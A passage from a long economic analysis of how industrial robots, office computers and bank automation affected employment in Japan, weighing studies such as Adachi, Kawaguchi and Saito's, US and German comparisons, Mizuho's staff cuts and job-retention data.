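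The critics' list leaves out young people looking for their first job. In 1983 Nissan hired fewer than half its usual number of school and university leavers. A manager at Zama told Shorrock that this was partly because employees were not quitting in a poor economy, which left the company with fewer places to fill. Any part of the cut that was due to robots fell on people who had no union, no transfer rights and no employer to consult them.

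## Measured effects of robots on employment, 1978 to 2017

To estimate how many people would have worked in Japanese manufacturing if robots had stayed expensive, economists compare industries or regions that had more reason to install robots with those that had less. Koshiro's study of X Motor cannot provide such an estimate. The most detailed one for Japan is in *Robots and Employment* by Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2022), published in the *Journal of Labor Economics* in 2024. They found that employment did better in industries where robots became cheaper faster, nearly the opposite of a well-known finding for the United States.

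The three economists digitized an annual survey in which Japan's robot industry association asked robot makers how many robots they had sold, for how much, to which industry and for what kind of work. The usable records start in 1978, more than a decade before comparable data for other countries. The economists combined these records with a government survey of about one million people that shows which industry each works in. The combined data cover 13 industries, 12 in manufacturing and one for everything else, over eight five-year periods, which gives only 104 observations.

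### How a robot can add jobs

Adachi and colleagues treat production as a range of tasks. People can do all of them, while robots can do only those that the technology of the day allows. Where a robot can do a task, they assume it is cheaper than a person, so firms hand over every task they can. Better technology can extend the range of robot tasks, and it can also make robots cheaper for the tasks they already do. Employment in an industry then changes according to this equation:

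d ln L = d ln A + (σ − ε) × d ln P + a

Each "d ln" is approximately a percentage change. L is employment, A measures the tasks left to people, P is the industry's unit cost (and, with full competition, its price), and a stands for changes that affect all industries alike. The equation contains three effects of robots:

- **Task shift.** When robots become able to do more tasks, A falls and employment falls with it.
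- **Substitution effect.** When robots lower unit cost by 1 percent, firms rely more on the cheap tasks that robots do, and employment falls by σ percent. The value of σ is high if firms can easily replace one task with another.
- **Scale effect.** The same 1 percent fall in cost lowers the product's price, customers buy ε percent more, and employment rises by ε percent.

Koshiro's "substitution effect" covered both losses, but the task shift happens only when robots take on new work. If robots only become cheaper at the work they already do, workers lose no tasks, and employment rises as long as ε is larger than σ.

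When robots take over new tasks, the model leaves open whether they add jobs or remove them. Consider a factory that has 100 workers, has no costs except wages, and needs its tasks in fixed proportions, so that σ is zero. If robots take over the work of two people at half the cost, unit cost falls by 1 percent and the factory needs 98 people for the same output. If the price also falls by 1 percent, sales have to rise by about 2 percent to bring employment back to 100. Sales of many products would not rise that much.

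### Why the study uses robot prices

Adachi and colleagues used the price of robots to estimate their effect on employment, since a lower price is a reason to buy robots that has nothing to do with demand for the product. Simply comparing the number of robots with the number of workers would be misleading, because when demand for cars booms, carmakers buy robots and hire people at the same time. Both numbers then rise even if each robot replaces someone.

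The price of welding robots fell steadily, while the price of assembly robots fell much less. Industries also bought different mixes of robots. From 1978 to 1982, welding robots made up about 46 percent of robot spending in transport equipment, which includes cars, and assembly robots made up 7 percent. In electrical machinery, the shares were 3 percent for welding and 76 percent for assembly. The economists calculated a robot price for each industry by averaging the logarithms of the prices for each kind of work, weighted by the industry's 1978 to 1982 spending shares. If welding robots became 10 percent cheaper and other robot prices stayed the same, the robot price would fall by almost 5 percent for transport equipment and by 0.3 percent for electrical machinery.

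Because the weights are fixed, an industry's later choices cannot affect its index through the mixture. The fall in welding robot prices also has a technical explanation. Most welding robots worked by repeating recorded movements, and press reports from the time describe manufacturers adopting numerical control and replacing hydraulic drives with electric motors.

The economists then asked whether employment grew more in industries where the robot price fell more. They removed permanent differences between industries and changes common to all industries in a given period. They also controlled for the age, sex and education of the workforce, imports, production abroad, and investment in software, research and other intangible assets. Because they removed the common changes, their estimate only compares industries with one another. A positive effect can mean that an industry shrank less than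 the others, and the estimate does not measure the change in Japan's total employment.

### What cheaper robots did to employment

When the robot price fell by 1 percent, industries used 1.54 percent more robots and employed 0.44 percent more people. In a 2021 column for RIETI, a Japanese government research institute, the same economists expressed this as 0.28 percent more employment for each 1 percent more robots. The margin of error around the 0.44 percent estimate runs from about 0.3 to 0.6 percent. The estimate varies more with the choice of control variables, from 0.27 to 0.84 percent.

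A 1 percent fall in robot prices was associated with a 0.62 percent rise in real output, as the scale effect requires. It was also associated with a 0.26 percent fall in product prices when the economists excluded electrical machinery, where progress in electronics was driving prices down sharply. With that industry included, they found no clear effect on prices. Dividing 0.62 by 0.26 suggests that sales rose by about 2.4 percent for each 1 percent fall in price. This is only a rough check because the two figures come from different samples, but it is close to the customer response needed for robots to add jobs in the factory example.

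Robots were a small share of costs, so a 1 percent fall in their price could not by itself lower the price of a car by 0.26 percent. Adachi and colleagues explain that robots became more capable as they became cheaper, and that the study's price index stands in for both changes. This is plausible, but it means that the 0.44 measures the combined effect of cheaper and better robots. They say they cannot divide it into the task shift, the substitution effect and the scale effect. The estimate would also include the effect of any other improvement that reached the same industries at the same time, if their controls missed it.

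### How well the estimate holds up

Large buyers may influence robot prices, and electrical machinery and transport equipment together made 68 percent of domestic purchases in 2017. To address this, Adachi and colleagues recalculated each industry's robot price from sales to other industries only, which gave an employment effect of 0.53, and from export prices, which gave 0.41. Leaving out the two big buyers raised the effect to 0.83. Dropping one kind of robot work at a time gave effects between 0.33 and 0.51. They also found no clear sign that the industries that later gained most from cheap robots had already been growing faster between 1979 and 1982, although a test with 13 industries could easily miss such a difference.

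Correcting robot prices for quality makes the estimated effect much smaller. A robot sold in 2017 could do far more than one sold in 1978, so the price of a given amount of robot work fell much further than the price of a robot. With corrected prices, a 1 percent fall raised employment by only 0.02 to 0.04 percent, rather than 0.44 percent, though the effect is still statistically significant. The smaller figure does not necessarily mean that robots created fewer jobs in total, because the corrected price also fell by a much larger percentage. But it does mean that multiplying 0.44 by a forecast of robot prices would not reliably predict the number of jobs.

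The choice of years is a more serious weakness. The economists repeated the estimate for shorter periods, with these results:

| Years included | Effect of 1% cheaper robots on employment | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–2017 | +0.44% | 0.08 |
| 1983–2017 | +0.41% | 0.22 |
| 1988–2017 | +0.56% | 0.31 |
| 1978–2012 | +0.22% | 0.20 |
| 1983–2012 | 0.00% | 0.23 |
| 1978–2007 | +0.11% | 0.26 |

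Without the last five years of data, the effect is not distinguishable from zero. Japan's stock of robots per worker rose fastest in the 1980s and was flat or falling from the 1990s on, so the gain in jobs shows up most clearly long after the robot boom. Adachi and colleagues conclude that a stable estimate needs a long period, which is fair with so few observations. But there is little statistical evidence that robots added jobs during the boom years for which Japan is famous. The evidence better supports the claim that no job loss is visible in those years.

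*Robots and industrial labor* (Dekle, 2020) provides some independent support, using Japanese industry data for 1979 to 2012. Dekle separately estimated the jobs that robots displaced, the jobs an industry gained because its own costs fell, and the jobs it gained because robots raised productivity and demand across the economy. He found no significant displacement. The gain from lower costs was significant only in some versions of the estimate, while the gain from economy-wide demand was large and significant in all of them.

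Dekle also finds that robots raised employment in Japan, using data that end before the five years on which the price study's estimate depends. In the price study, the industries that bought robots gained employment relative to other industries, whereas in Dekle's they gained mainly because demand rose across the economy. This economy-wide effect is his largest estimate, but it needs the most caution because it is hard to separate from other causes of growth.

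### More people working shorter hours

Adachi and colleagues also compared Japan's commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work. They followed each zone over 15-year periods and predicted which would get more robots from each zone's industries in 1979 and how far robot prices later fell in those industries. According to their results table, one more robot per 1,000 workers raised a zone's employment by 1.9 percent. Their introduction gives 2.2 percent, the figure they had published in the RIETI column. The difference is small compared with the margin of error, which runs from about 0.1 to 3.8 percent.

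Population rose by almost as much, 1.8 percent, so the share of residents with a job did not change noticeably. In the column, the economists suggested that robots kept people from leaving for other regions. If so, some of the jobs gained in one zone would otherwise have gone to another. Manufacturing employment rose by 5.9 percent, and the economists found no clear change in other sectors.

Average hours per worker fell by 1.9 percent while hourly wages rose by 4.0 percent. Employment rose by 1.9 percent, so total hours worked barely changed. Each worker earned about 2 percent more for less time. The economists describe this as work-sharing. It is a good outcome for workers, but the rise in employment isn't evidence that robots increased how much human work employers needed.

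The table shows how the effects differed between groups. The letters "n.s." mark estimates that are not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Group | Employment in the industry, robots 1% cheaper | Employment in the zone, one more robot per 1,000 workers | Hours per worker in the zone | Hourly wage in the zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | +0.44% | +1.9% | −1.9% | +4.0% |
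| High school graduates | +0.43% | +2.5% | −2.0% | +3.4% |
| University graduates | +0.47% | +2.6% (n.s.) | −1.1% (n.s.) | +4.3% |
| Women | +0.43% | +1.8% (n.s.) | −1.4% (n.s.) | +4.3% |
| Aged 35 or under | +0.51% | +2.2% (n.s.) | −2.1% | +5.0% |
| Aged 50 or over | +0.61% | +0.5% (n.s.) | −0.8% (n.s.) | +4.6% |

Hourly wages rose for every group, somewhat more for university graduates than for high school graduates. Older workers gained the most in the comparison of industries but hardly at all in the comparison of regions. This conflict matters because seniority pay made them the most expensive staff to keep. Young workers did not lose out in either comparison, even though Nissan cut hiring in 1983. Those cuts came in a year of poor sales, and an average over four decades can easily hide them.

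The study does not separate regular from non-regular workers, or employees of large firms from those of small firms, so it cannot show whether people with lifetime employment gained at the expense of those without it.

### The United States and Germany

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) found that robots reduced both employment and wages in the United States between 1990 and 2007. Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each commuting zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and how quickly the same industries in Europe were adopting robots. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered local wages by 0.77 percent and the local employment-to-population ratio by 0.39 percentage points, or about six jobs per robot. Construction, shops and personal services in the affected zones also lost jobs, because local people had less to spend. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated a smaller national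 fall in the employment ratio, 0.2 percentage points or 3.3 jobs per robot, because other regions benefited from cheaper goods and from the profits.

Germany's results fall between those of the United States and Japan. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) studied 402 German regions from 1994 to 2014 with a method close to the American one. They found that each robot was associated with 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs and about two more jobs in other sectors, mostly in business services. Total employment did not change. When they accounted for similar shocks to regions with similar industries, neither the loss nor the gain was clearly different from zero. It is therefore less certain that jobs in other sectors replaced those lost in manufacturing than that robots had no large effect on total employment.

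The table gives the estimated effects of one more robot per 1,000 workers in a region.

| Outcome | Japan, 1978–2017 | United States, 1990–2007 | Germany, 1994–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total employment | +1.9% | −1.7% | +0.1% (n.s.) |
| Employment-to-population ratio | +0.1 points (n.s.) | −0.4 points | 0.0 points (n.s.) |
| Manufacturing employment | +5.9% | Fell | −0.5% (n.s.) |
| Average wages | +4.0% | −0.8% | 0.0% (n.s.) |

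People usually cite the contrast between +1.9 and −1.7 percent. The employment-to-population ratio makes Japan look less exceptional and closer to Germany, because it leaves out the effect of people moving or staying. The studies also cover different decades, and the Japanese study uses robot prices while the other two use robot adoption in other countries.

In an earlier study of Japan, Adachi, Kainuma and colleagues (2019) followed the American approach, using the same international robot data as Acemoglu and Restrepo. They found no clear relationship between robots and total local employment, and a positive one in manufacturing. The gain in total employment therefore depends on the method, but even the American method does not show a loss in Japan like the one found in the United States.

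The German study has the best evidence on individual workers because it uses social security records that track people over time. Manufacturing workers in regions with more robots were more likely to stay at their original plant. About three quarters of that increase came from people who changed occupations within the plant, typically to one with better pay and less routine work. Those who had to leave their plant, industry or sector lost earnings. Among groups of newcomers, young people entering their first job accounted for the largest share of the fall in manufacturing jobs, and they more often began their careers in services instead.

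German employers responded much as Japanese firms did at the time, transferring existing staff and hiring fewer newcomers, but they did so without Japanese-style lifetime employment. Dauth and colleagues found that workers' tendency to stay at the same plant was twice as strong in regions with higher union membership, and that manufacturing lost about a third as many jobs there as in regions with weak unions. They caution that these regions may differ in other ways. Still, the pattern suggests that worker protections other than Japan's can also lead firms to keep and retrain their current staff.

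### What could explain the Japanese result

In the later version of their study, Adachi and colleagues found that sales within Japan rose by 0.83 percent for each 1 percent fall in the robot price, while exports did not grow. They concluded that other countries could have the same experience, since it did not depend on selling abroad. Their 2021 RIETI column had instead credited exports of cars and electrical machinery with much of the expansion that protected jobs.

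Domestic demand was probably the main support for jobs across manufacturing, though exports probably mattered more for the carmakers. The margin of error for exports includes a gain of 0.5 percent, which would be important in an industry that exported a third of its output, as transport equipment did around 1980. An average across 13 industries is also a poor guide to a single plant such as Nissan's at Zama, which exported most of its cars.

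Jobs building robots do not appear to explain Japan's gain in employment. Japanese manufacturers supplied 98 to 99 percent of the country's robots between 1996 and 2017, so Japan kept work that a country importing robots would create abroad. But very few people build robots, and the estimate stayed at 0.44 when the economists removed them from the employment figures. Having domestic manufacturers does not explain why Japan started so early either. American robot technology was ahead in the early 1970s, and Kawasaki began by licensing it from Unimation.

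Starting early might have helped employment by giving Japanese firms an advantage while competitors still welded by hand. If so, the employment gains should be largest in the early decades. The estimated gains are instead larger in later periods, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out this explanation.

Labor institutions are the remaining explanation, and the one that matters most for whether Japan's experience can be repeated. Adachi and colleagues argue in an appendix that long-term employment, seniority pay, profit-related bonuses and enterprise unions made workers less afraid of robots. In 2021 they interviewed managers and officers at the robot manufacturers Kawasaki, Yaskawa and Fanuc. All of them named Japanese employment practices as the reason factories had adopted robots so eagerly by the 1980s, and said that adoption had not put people out of work. Adachi and colleagues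 also cite a 1982 newspaper interview in which the head of a machine-tool company made the same point. He contrasted Japan with Western countries, where unions organized by occupation made it hard to move a lathe operator to other work.

These witnesses knew the industry well, but they sold robots and were mostly looking back almost forty years. Their account also explains only why firms bought robots early, not why employment rose afterward. The study does not isolate lifetime employment as the cause of Japan's result, because the regressions do not measure lifetime employment and every industry in the sample operated under the same national laws and customs. To isolate that cause, researchers would need to compare firms that promised lifetime employment with firms that did not, in industries where robot prices fell equally.

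*Robotics Technology and Firm level Employment Adjustment in Japan* (2020) provides the closest evidence from inside Japanese firms, using employment figures for individual divisions of manufacturing companies. In industries that installed more robots, firms both created and eliminated jobs at a higher rate. Companies moving staff between divisions, as Nissan and X Motor did, would produce this pattern, but so would firms that let some people go and hired others.

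Growth in production has stronger support than any institutional explanation. Kawaguchi, one of the three economists, wrote in a Japanese summary of the work that whether a new technology adds jobs depends on whether higher productivity leads to more production. The estimates for output fit that view. Lifetime employment may have determined which workers kept their jobs as production grew, and how willingly they accepted the machines, without being the reason there was work for them.

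### Robots in nursing homes

Most of this evidence is about factories. Japan's nursing homes are one of the few service industries where researchers have studied robots closely, and a different group gained most there than in factories. Care employers also struggle to keep staff, a problem that manufacturers in the 1980s had only in their least pleasant jobs.

Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, compared nursing homes in places with different subsidies for buying robots. Like falling prices in the manufacturing study, the subsidies give a reason to adopt robots that does not depend on how well a particular home is doing. They found that robots increased employment, with the additional care workers and nurses on flexible contracts. Homes with robots also had less difficulty keeping staff. Regular nurses, however, earned less per month. The researchers think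 this reflects a lighter burden of care, which may be right, but lower pay is still a loss for nurses who would have preferred the extra work.

*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2025), a later study by the same researchers, followed individual homes over time and recorded which robots they used and for which tasks. It again found higher employment and better retention in homes that adopted robots. The relationship was strongest for non-regular care workers, who also gained in the earlier study, and for monitoring robots, which watch over residents. Homes that were doing well may have been more likely both to buy robots and to hire people, so this is weaker evidence that robots caused the gains than the comparison of subsidies.

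Robots took over a larger share of the tasks they were built for, and care workers spent more of their time on what Lee and colleagues call "human touch" tasks. Residents had fewer pressure ulcers, and staff restrained them less often. In a research brief, Lee and colleagues suggest that lower turnover helped, because staff who stay know what each resident needs. They also report more falls in homes with mobility robots, which help residents move around, possibly because frail people were attempting more.

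Robots benefited different workers in nursing homes than at carmakers, although both operated under the same Japanese employment law. Who benefits therefore depends on both national institutions and whether the employer has too many workers or too few.

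## Computers in offices and banks, 1980 to 2019

The computers that entered Japanese offices from the 1980s on are a closer precedent for AI than welding robots, because clerks work with text, figures and records, as AI systems now do. The computers came later than the robots and changed work more slowly. JILPT's 2018 lecture dates office automation to the 1980s, when personal computers came into wide use. In the same years, banks were connecting branch terminals and cash machines to central computers.

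In many Japanese offices of the late 1980s and early 1990s, the usual machine was a dedicated word processor, and different makes were incompatible. A clerk could type and correct a letter faster on one, but could not easily pass the file to a colleague who had a different make. Companies moved to compatible word-processing and spreadsheet software only in the late 1990s, and were then slow to use the internet for dealing with customers and other firms.

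The lecture links this delay to how Japanese companies divided work. Western offices kept duties strictly separate and so had a strong need to exchange data over networks, while Japanese colleagues shared information through close contact. If this is right, the loose job boundaries that made it easy to move a welder to another line also gave offices less reason to computerize. The lecture offers no measurements to support this argument. But slow adoption, whatever its cause, presumably gave companies more time to reduce clerical staff by not replacing people who left.

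Unions had expected trouble sooner. In the 1984 survey, they named surplus labor as the biggest problem for offices as well as factories. Klay reports that all four national federations also worried that long hours at display terminals would cause stress and harm workers' health, and two of them, Sohyo and Shinsanbetsu, had guidelines on such work by 1985. Domei wanted employers to take particular care to protect opportunities for women and older workers. Women did much of the clerical work and rarely had lifetime employment.

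### Clerical jobs as short careers

Japan passed the Equal Employment Opportunity Act in 1985, but according to JILPT's lecture, it was not binding. A growing number of companies responded by creating two tracks. They put all their male employees on the career track (*sogo-shoku*), which led to successive promotions, and the vast majority of women on the non-career track (*ippan-shoku*), where they remained rank-and-file staff. Companies began to use women as core staff in earnest only in this century, after a 1997 amendment to the Act.

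The non-career track made clerical jobs much easier to cut, because employers expected the women on it to leave after a few years. Suppose a company has 1,000 clerks who stay for five years on average. About 200 leave each year, and if the company hires only 100 replacements, it has 900 clerks a year later without dismissing anyone. Among 1,000 career-track employees who stay for 33 years, only about 30 leave each year. Even if the company stops hiring for that track, it needs more than three years to lose 100 people.

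The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a company could computerize clerical work without dismissing the regular male employees it had promised to keep. Instead, it hired fewer young women. Because the women it would otherwise have hired never joined the company, they are not counted as dismissals, and neither are the school leavers Nissan did not take on in 1983.

Agency staff gave companies another way to adjust. Under the Worker Dispatching Act of 1985, an agency employs workers and sends them to client companies, which direct their daily work. A client that no longer needs a typist can end its contract with the agency without dismissing anyone. At first the Act allowed this only for listed specialized jobs, such as operating office machines. Amendments in 1999 and 2003 opened most other occupations, including factory work, and a 2012 amendment made it illegal in principle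 to supply agency workers by the day. According to the lecture, few people regarded the arrangement as a social problem because the early agency workers were mostly women and men's employment changed little.

Companies had other reasons to use the two tracks and agency staff, above all lower wages, so the spread of these practices doesn't show how much office work computers eliminated. Data on occupations are more useful for that.

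### Which office jobs shrank

Many economists expect computers to reduce the number of routine clerical and production jobs, which often pay middling wages, while well-paid analytical jobs and low-paid personal service jobs grow. Researchers call this job polarization and have documented it in the United States since the 1980s. In *Examination of the Occupational Polarization Hypothesis*, published in English in JILPT's *Japan Labor Issues* (2026), Sano tested whether it also happened in Japan.

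Sano used individual records from the government's Employment Status Survey for 2007 and 2017, covering people aged 18 to 69 who were not students and worked at least 20 hours a week. She ranked 231 occupations by their average hourly earnings in 2007 and split them into five groups, each with about a fifth of all workers. The three lower groups' shares of workers fell by 1.1, 0.7 and 2.6 percentage points, from the bottom up, and the two upper groups' shares rose by 2.8 and 1.5 points. This pattern differs from polarization, in which the middle shrinks and both ends grow.

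Sano calls this a moderate upgrading of the job structure. The pattern held when she changed the minimum number of hours and when she adjusted pay for age, sex, type of employment and firm size. The upgrading was weaker than in Europe, where the top group grew by roughly 5 points in Germany, 6 in Sweden and 7.5 in the United Kingdom over a similar period.

Clerical work as a whole did not shrink. Five of the survey's eight clerical occupations changed enough to appear in Sano's lists of the largest gains and losses.

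| Clerical occupation | Pay group in 2007 | Share of workers, 2007 | Share of workers, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other general clerical workers | Top | 6.89% | 7.83% |
| Comprehensive clerical workers | Middle | 4.48% | 3.48% |
| General affairs and human affairs workers | Second highest | 2.36% | 2.65% |
| Sales clerical workers | Second highest | 1.08% | 1.85% |
| Production-related clerical workers | Second highest | 0.74% | 1.18% |
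| These five together | | 15.55% | 16.99% |

The other three, accountancy clerks, receptionists and telephone receptionists, are not on the list of losses, so each can have lost at most about a quarter of a percentage point. The clerical share of employment therefore rose by at least 0.7 points in a decade when computers were in general use.

In Japan, the share of employment fell most for comprehensive clerical workers, who do general routine office work. Applying the shares to Sano's totals gives a fall in their number from about 2.5 million to 1.9 million. About three quarters of these workers were women. The clerical occupations that grew fastest involve more non-routine work, such as analysis or dealing with people. Women also accounted for more than three quarters of the increase in the share of "other general clerical workers", the best-paid category.

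This fits the theory that computers replace routine tasks, but it doesn't show what happened to the women who had done them, because the survey interviewed different people in each year. Some clerks may have moved up to the better jobs, or retired while younger women with degrees took those jobs. Women as a group were not losing access to work, since their employment rate rose from 62.3 to 68.9 percent. The expansion of elderly care helped. After long-term care insurance began in 2000, care work moved out of the home, and care workers rose from 1.44 to 2.38 percent of Sano's sample between 2007 and 2017.

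Some of the movement between occupations may come from changes in how officials classified workers. In the same data, the share of car assembly workers more than triples, from 0.19 to 0.69 percent, which is hard to believe for an established industry. Reclassification could also explain part of the shift from routine to non-routine clerks. The rise in total clerical work is more reliable, because moving a clerk from one clerical category to another doesn't change the total.

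"Upgrading" also describes occupations, not workers' contracts. The share of non-regular workers rose in 12 of the 15 fastest-growing occupations, including the best-paid clerical one. Sano ranks occupations by their average pay in 2007, so a low-paid agency clerk counts as holding a top-group job if her occupation is in that group.

The results cannot be projected back to the 1980s either, because the survey's occupational data before 2002 exist only in broader groups. In a 2010 study that Sano cites, Ikenaga and Kambayashi tracked routine and non-routine tasks back to 1960, and its title refers to long-term polarization and a growing amount of non-routine work. The surplus of clerks that unions had predicted did not appear in the totals between 2007 and 2017, although the most routine clerical occupation lost about a quarter of its workers.

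### The banks' plans of 2017

In 2017 Japan's three largest banking groups, Mizuho, Mitsubishi UFJ (MUFG) and Sumitomo Mitsui, announced plans to reduce their need for staff. They intended to use robotic process automation, software that uses the same screens and forms as a clerk, along with AI and other technology. The Japan Times (2017) put the combined reduction at work equivalent to 33,000 jobs. It reported fears that many employees would lose their positions, especially those hired during the boom of the late 1980s and early 1990s.

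That total combines reductions in work with reductions in staff. Arab News Japan explained in 2020 that MUFG's main bank wanted to eliminate work equivalent to 9,500 jobs by fiscal 2023, which ended in March 2024, but expected to employ only 6,000 fewer people. The Citizen's *Japan bank Mizuho eyes cutting workforce by one-third* had described the 9,500 as job cuts. Sumitomo Mitsui's figure of 4,000 also measured work. Slides that its banking arm, SMBC, presented in 2018 show that it meant to use this capacity for sales, planning and other valuable work, and to improve working conditions.

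Only Mizuho's figure of 19,000 consisted entirely of staff cuts. At Mizuho Financial Group's results presentation in November 2017, chief executive Yasuhiro Sato told investors that the aim was to reduce staff, not to transfer people between businesses. The group planned to shrink from about 80,000 people to 60,000 by fiscal 2026, with total cuts reaching 8,000 by fiscal 2021 and 14,000 by fiscal 2024. CFO, a finance magazine, reported that the 19,000 included full-time and part-time positions.

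Software robots could account for only a small part of these numbers. Sato expected them to save 300,000 hours in fiscal 2017, equal to the work of 150 people, or less than 1 percent of the planned reduction. Sumitomo Mitsui was further ahead. SMFG's *Enhancement of productivity with the implementation of RPA (Robotic Process Automation)* (2017) announced that the group had set up a productivity department that April. Slides by 山田 and 京谷, in *RPA+OCR、紙とデジタルの親和性はいかに？*, show that the group had automated 1.6 million hours of work by September 2018, equal to the work of 800 people. Its three-year goal was 3 million hours, or 1,500 people, well under half of the 4,000.

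The rest had to come from other changes. Sumitomo Mitsui was redesigning all 430 of its branches, merging two securities firms and centralizing purchasing and back-office work. Mizuho planned to close about 100 of its 500 locations and to simplify its computer systems. Sato gave both technology and weak earnings as reasons for the plan. Interest rates were negative, and large companies with good credit ratings had almost stopped borrowing. A bank in that position would probably have cut staff even without new software.

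The three could do this without mass dismissals because of the ages of their staff. MUFG's bank expected many of the people it had hired in the boom to retire and planned to recruit fewer graduates. The Japan Times (2020) reported in April that the bank had raised its reduction target from 6,000 to 8,000, a fifth of its nearly 40,000 employees. A spokeswoman told Reuters that the bank had not announced this figure, but confirmed that reductions were ahead of the original plan.

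Sumitomo Mitsui also relied on attrition to reduce its staff, but its reports give different figures for the reduction. *Corporate Infrastructure Supporting Value Creation*, from SMBC Group's 2020 report, puts it at 4,900 people under the previous business plan, while the 2021 version puts it at 3,300. Under the next plan, the group aimed to cut a further 6,500 people, then raised the target to 7,000, all through natural attrition in Japan.

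### What became of Mizuho's 19,000

Mizuho's plan is the easiest to check because the group publishes its staff numbers every year. The figures here come from its securities reports of June 2017 and June 2026, which list temporary staff separately, as an average over the year.

| End of March | Employees | Temporary staff | Total | Reduction since 2017 | Planned reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
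| 2017 | 59,179 | 20,219 | 79,398 | | |
| 2022 | 52,420 | 14,019 | 66,439 | 12,959 | 8,000 |
| 2023 | 51,212 | 13,190 | 64,402 | 14,996 | |
| 2024 | 52,307 | 12,911 | 65,218 | 14,180 | |
| 2025 | 52,554 | 12,702 | 65,256 | 14,142 | 14,000 |
| 2026 | 52,427 | 12,112 | 64,539 | 14,859 | |
| 2027 | | | | | 19,000 |

Mizuho exceeded its first target for job cuts by almost 5,000 and narrowly met its second, but it will probably miss the last. To reach 19,000 cuts by March 2027, it would have to lose about 4,100 people in one year, and its total staff has hardly changed since March 2023.

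Most of the reduction among employees came in a few years. Mizuho still had 59,132 employees, excluding temporary staff, in March 2019, according to Stock Analysis' *Mizuho Financial Group Employees* (2026), and the largest yearly fall, 2,772, came in the year to March 2021. The whole plan required reducing staff by about 1,900 people a year, or 2.4 percent of the original total. If a company's employees stay for 35 years and their ages are evenly spread, nearly 3 percent leave each year, so retirement and cautious hiring could in principle have achieved most of the reduction.

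Temporary workers were a quarter of the staff in 2017 but made up more than half of the reduction. Their number fell by 8,107, or 40 percent, while the number of other employees fell by 6,752, or 11 percent. Sato had said that people often asked him whether the cuts would fall on low-paid temporary workers, and had answered that the plan was aimed at generalists on the managerial track. The actual cuts look closer to what those people suspected.

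The reports give only net totals for Mizuho's staff, so they don't separate retirements, resignations, transfers and expired contracts. They don't prove that the bank let 8,000 temporary workers go. Some may have become permanent employees, which would lower the temporary total and raise the permanent one, and others may have left by choice. Sato also planned to retrain back-office staff as advisers in the branches, but the totals don't show how many made that move.

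Changes in the group's structure also distort the employee count. Mizuho bought Greenhill, an American advisory firm, in December 2023, which helps explain why the number rose that year. A custody bank that was a Mizuho subsidiary in 2017 has since become part of a larger one in which Mizuho holds 27 percent, so Mizuho no longer counts its staff. By 2026 the group also had a subsidiary near Mumbai, which it did not have in 2017, for contract office work and technology support. Some clerical work may therefore have moved to India rather than been automated.

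Mizuho's finances had meanwhile turned out far better than Sato feared. Net profit was 1,249 billion yen in fiscal 2025, about twice the 604 billion of fiscal 2016, and a bank with rising profits is under less pressure to cut the last 4,000 people. It is still reducing clerical work, however. FStech's *Mizuho to replace 5,000 administrative roles with AI* reports that the group cut about 10,000 such roles over the decade to fiscal 2025 by digitizing work, and intends to remove another 5,000 through redeployment, attrition and reduced hiring.

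## How firms kept their core employees after 1990, and who paid

Japanese share and land prices collapsed in the early 1990s, and the economy then grew slowly for most of three decades. According to Chuma, manufacturing lost 2.2 million jobs between 1992 and 1999, about a million more than in the late 1970s, and this time few other industries were hiring enough to make up for the losses. Unemployment rose from 2.1 percent in 1991 to 4.7 percent in 1999. The best available measurements show that people who had already settled in a firm mostly stayed, although many commentators announced the end of lifetime employment.

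### Job retention from 1982 to 2022

Kambayashi and Kato (2026), in *Long-term Employment in Japan*, used the Employment Status Survey, the household survey of about a million people on which Sano's study of clerical jobs also relies. The government repeats it every five years with different people, so economists cannot follow individuals. Kambayashi and Kato instead compared groups, using this formula:

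ten-year job retention rate = P(age X + 10, tenure Y + 10, year Z + 10) ÷ P(age X, tenure Y, year Z)

Tenure is the number of years someone has worked for their current firm, and P is the share of the population who are employees of a given age and tenure. Suppose that 5 percent of male graduates in 2012 were employees aged 30 to 34 with at least five years of tenure. If 4 percent of male graduates in 2022 were employees aged 40 to 44 with at least 15 years of tenure, the retention rate is 4 ÷ 5, or 80 percent.

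The surveys from 1982 to 2022 give ten-year retention rates for seven overlapping decades. Core employees here are prime-age workers (30 to 44) with at least five years in the same firm. In every decade, about 80 percent of male graduates in this group stayed for the next ten years, so only a little over 2 percent left each year. Retention was lower for men without degrees and for women, but Kambayashi and Kato found no downward trend for them either. Japan's output fell by nearly 6 percent in 2009 and by more than 4 percent in 2020 without visibly changing these figures.

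American employees had less security than Japanese employees, even in good years. *Long-Term Employment and Job Security over the Past 25 Years* (Kambayashi and Kato, 2017) applied the same method to both countries. Among American male graduates aged 30 to 34 with at least five years in their firm, the retention rate fell from close to 60 percent in the 1980s to around 40 percent in the 1990s, during a long expansion.

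Two groups of workers in Japan did lose job security. Retention of prime-age workers with less than five years in their firm fell until the decade beginning in 1997, then leveled off. Retention fell most among male graduates aged 20 to 24 with less than five years in their firm. More than 70 percent of those employed in 1982 stayed at their firm for the next ten years, compared with about 30 percent of those employed in 2012.

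The result for core employees is more credible because it comes from a household survey, which avoids a problem with the employer wage survey used in some earlier studies. Kawaguchi and Ueno warned in 2013 that employers might not randomly select the employees they reported on, which could exaggerate job stability.

But the figures for core employees include part-time and fixed-term staff as well as regular workers, so a shop assistant whose firm has renewed her contract for six years counts as a core employee. The retention rate also does not measure what happens to people who stay, who may have to change their trade or move across the country.

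### The closure of car production at Zama

Nissan's heavily automated Zama plant near Tokyo was a showpiece in the 1980s. On February 23, 1993, the company announced that it would stop making cars there in the spring of 1995. Yahata, a researcher who studied the plan as it developed, described it that July in the Japan Institute of Labour's *Japan Labor Bulletin* (1993).

Nissan was closing the line because it had too much factory capacity, not because robots had made the workers unnecessary. Its car production had fallen from a peak of 2.3 million to 2.11 million in 1992, and it had just made its first operating loss since its shares were listed in Tokyo. It had also built an expensive second factory in Kyushu, in the far southwest, that did not have enough cars to build. Four well-used assembly plants would cost less than five underused ones. Nissan planned to cut its workforce of 53,000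 by 5,000 through reduced hiring and unfilled vacancies. It also planned to lend 2,500 people to car dealers, 900 more than before.

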